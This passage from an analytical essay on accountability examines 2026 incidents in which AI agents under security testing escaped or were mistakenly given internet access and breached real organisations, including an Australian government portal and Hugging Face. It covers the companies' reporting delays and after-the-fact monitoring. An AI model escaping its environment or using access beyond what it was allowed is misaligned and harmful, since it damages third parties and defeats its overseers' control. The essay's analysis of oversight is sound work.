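| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
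| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to report what it knew, and the Australian government took nine more to tell its own leaders. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the response "not good enough". He said the company had wanted more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as "a technical situation" and looked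 for technical counterparts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Nobody approved this intrusion, even by signing something unread. The volume of agent runs helps explain why OpenAI missed it for weeks, since the review that uncovered it covered billions of runs, far more than people could read. But Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen and raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. If software could do this in October, the obstacle in June was probably that OpenAI hadn't built or switched on such monitoring, rather than a limit on human attention.

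The reporting delay seems to stem from system architecture on both sides. OpenAI apparently had no rule for telling a foreign government about a breach, and Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. Incentives may also have contributed. A company has a reason to put off bad news, though nothing released so far shows that anyone at OpenAI delayed for that reason. On the government's side, an official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Expecting questions can sometimes make people inform others faster, and an adviser to the minister suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

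Kwon said that OpenAI reported a later breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. This doesn't show which explanation fits the earlier delay, because OpenAI had changed its procedures and by then also had much more to lose from another delay.

The hearing comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability. A senior executive explained the company's conduct, the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and in October the government was considering whether the company had broken the law. But Kwon agreed that the breach might not have become known if OpenAI hadn't emailed. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

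### One contractor and four developers

In other incidents that summer, AI models attacked real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that an error had let its model Claude reach the internet in a handful of 141,006 test runs, some as early as April, and that Claude had breached three organisations. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a company that runs such tests (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents within a week. Google disclosed its incident last, seven weeks after the first disclosure, although Irregular says it had told all four developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

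The companies assign the fault to different places. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model access to the internet. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no escape from a secure environment. Irregular later declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Irregular wasn't the only partner with a problem, because OpenAI's update also described a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test.

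A component fault is the most plausible cause of these breaches, since the test environment should have been closed and wasn't. It explains less well why nobody noticed from April to July. Someone should have confirmed that the environment was isolated, but a developer could easily have assumed that Irregular had done it, while Irregular relied on the developer's instructions. That would be the "verification vacuum" that EAIR describes, in which each party's records name somebody else. The contracts might show who was responsible for checking, but the companies haven't published them.

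OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping their test environment in July. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, not because a contractor had left access open. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which suggests they were at least considering legal action.

By mid-September, the reported consequences of the incidents involving Irregular were mainly embarrassment and extra work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulators for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Each developer has given some account of its own incident, but the organisations that Anthropic's models breached haven't been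 publicly named, so outsiders can't easily find out whether anyone compensated them.

### Which failures become notorious

Several of these cases contain good evidence that managers knew what they were doing. Such evidence is often the reason we have heard of a case, so we can't infer that most accountability gaps are like this. ProPublica had Cigna's spreadsheets and presentations, Holmes could order ministers and officials to testify, and a camera in Uber's car had recorded Vasquez.

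Suppose there are 1,000 accountability gaps, and that in 100 of them managers knew about the problem and left a written record. If 20 per cent of those 100 become public, but 1 per cent of the other 900 do, we will hear of 20 cases with a record and 9 without. Knowing misconduct would then account for 69 per cent of the public cases and 10 per cent of all cases.

The bias also favours explanations that blame a single person. A prosecutor can charge an operator who was looking at her phone, but not an approval rule that developed over several years under different managers. The most complete gaps may never become cases, because if nobody can tell that software caused the harm, or whose software it was, there is nobody to sue or call to a hearing. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, made a similar point about the breaches: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started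 looking for them."

Researchers could reduce this bias by starting from ordinary decisions instead of scandals. A regulator with access to insurers' files could draw 500 denied claims at random, ask the doctor who signed each one to explain it, and then try to find out why some couldn't. Most files would probably contain no incriminating memo, so the regulator would have to work out from staffing, pay and approval rules why the doctor had signed.
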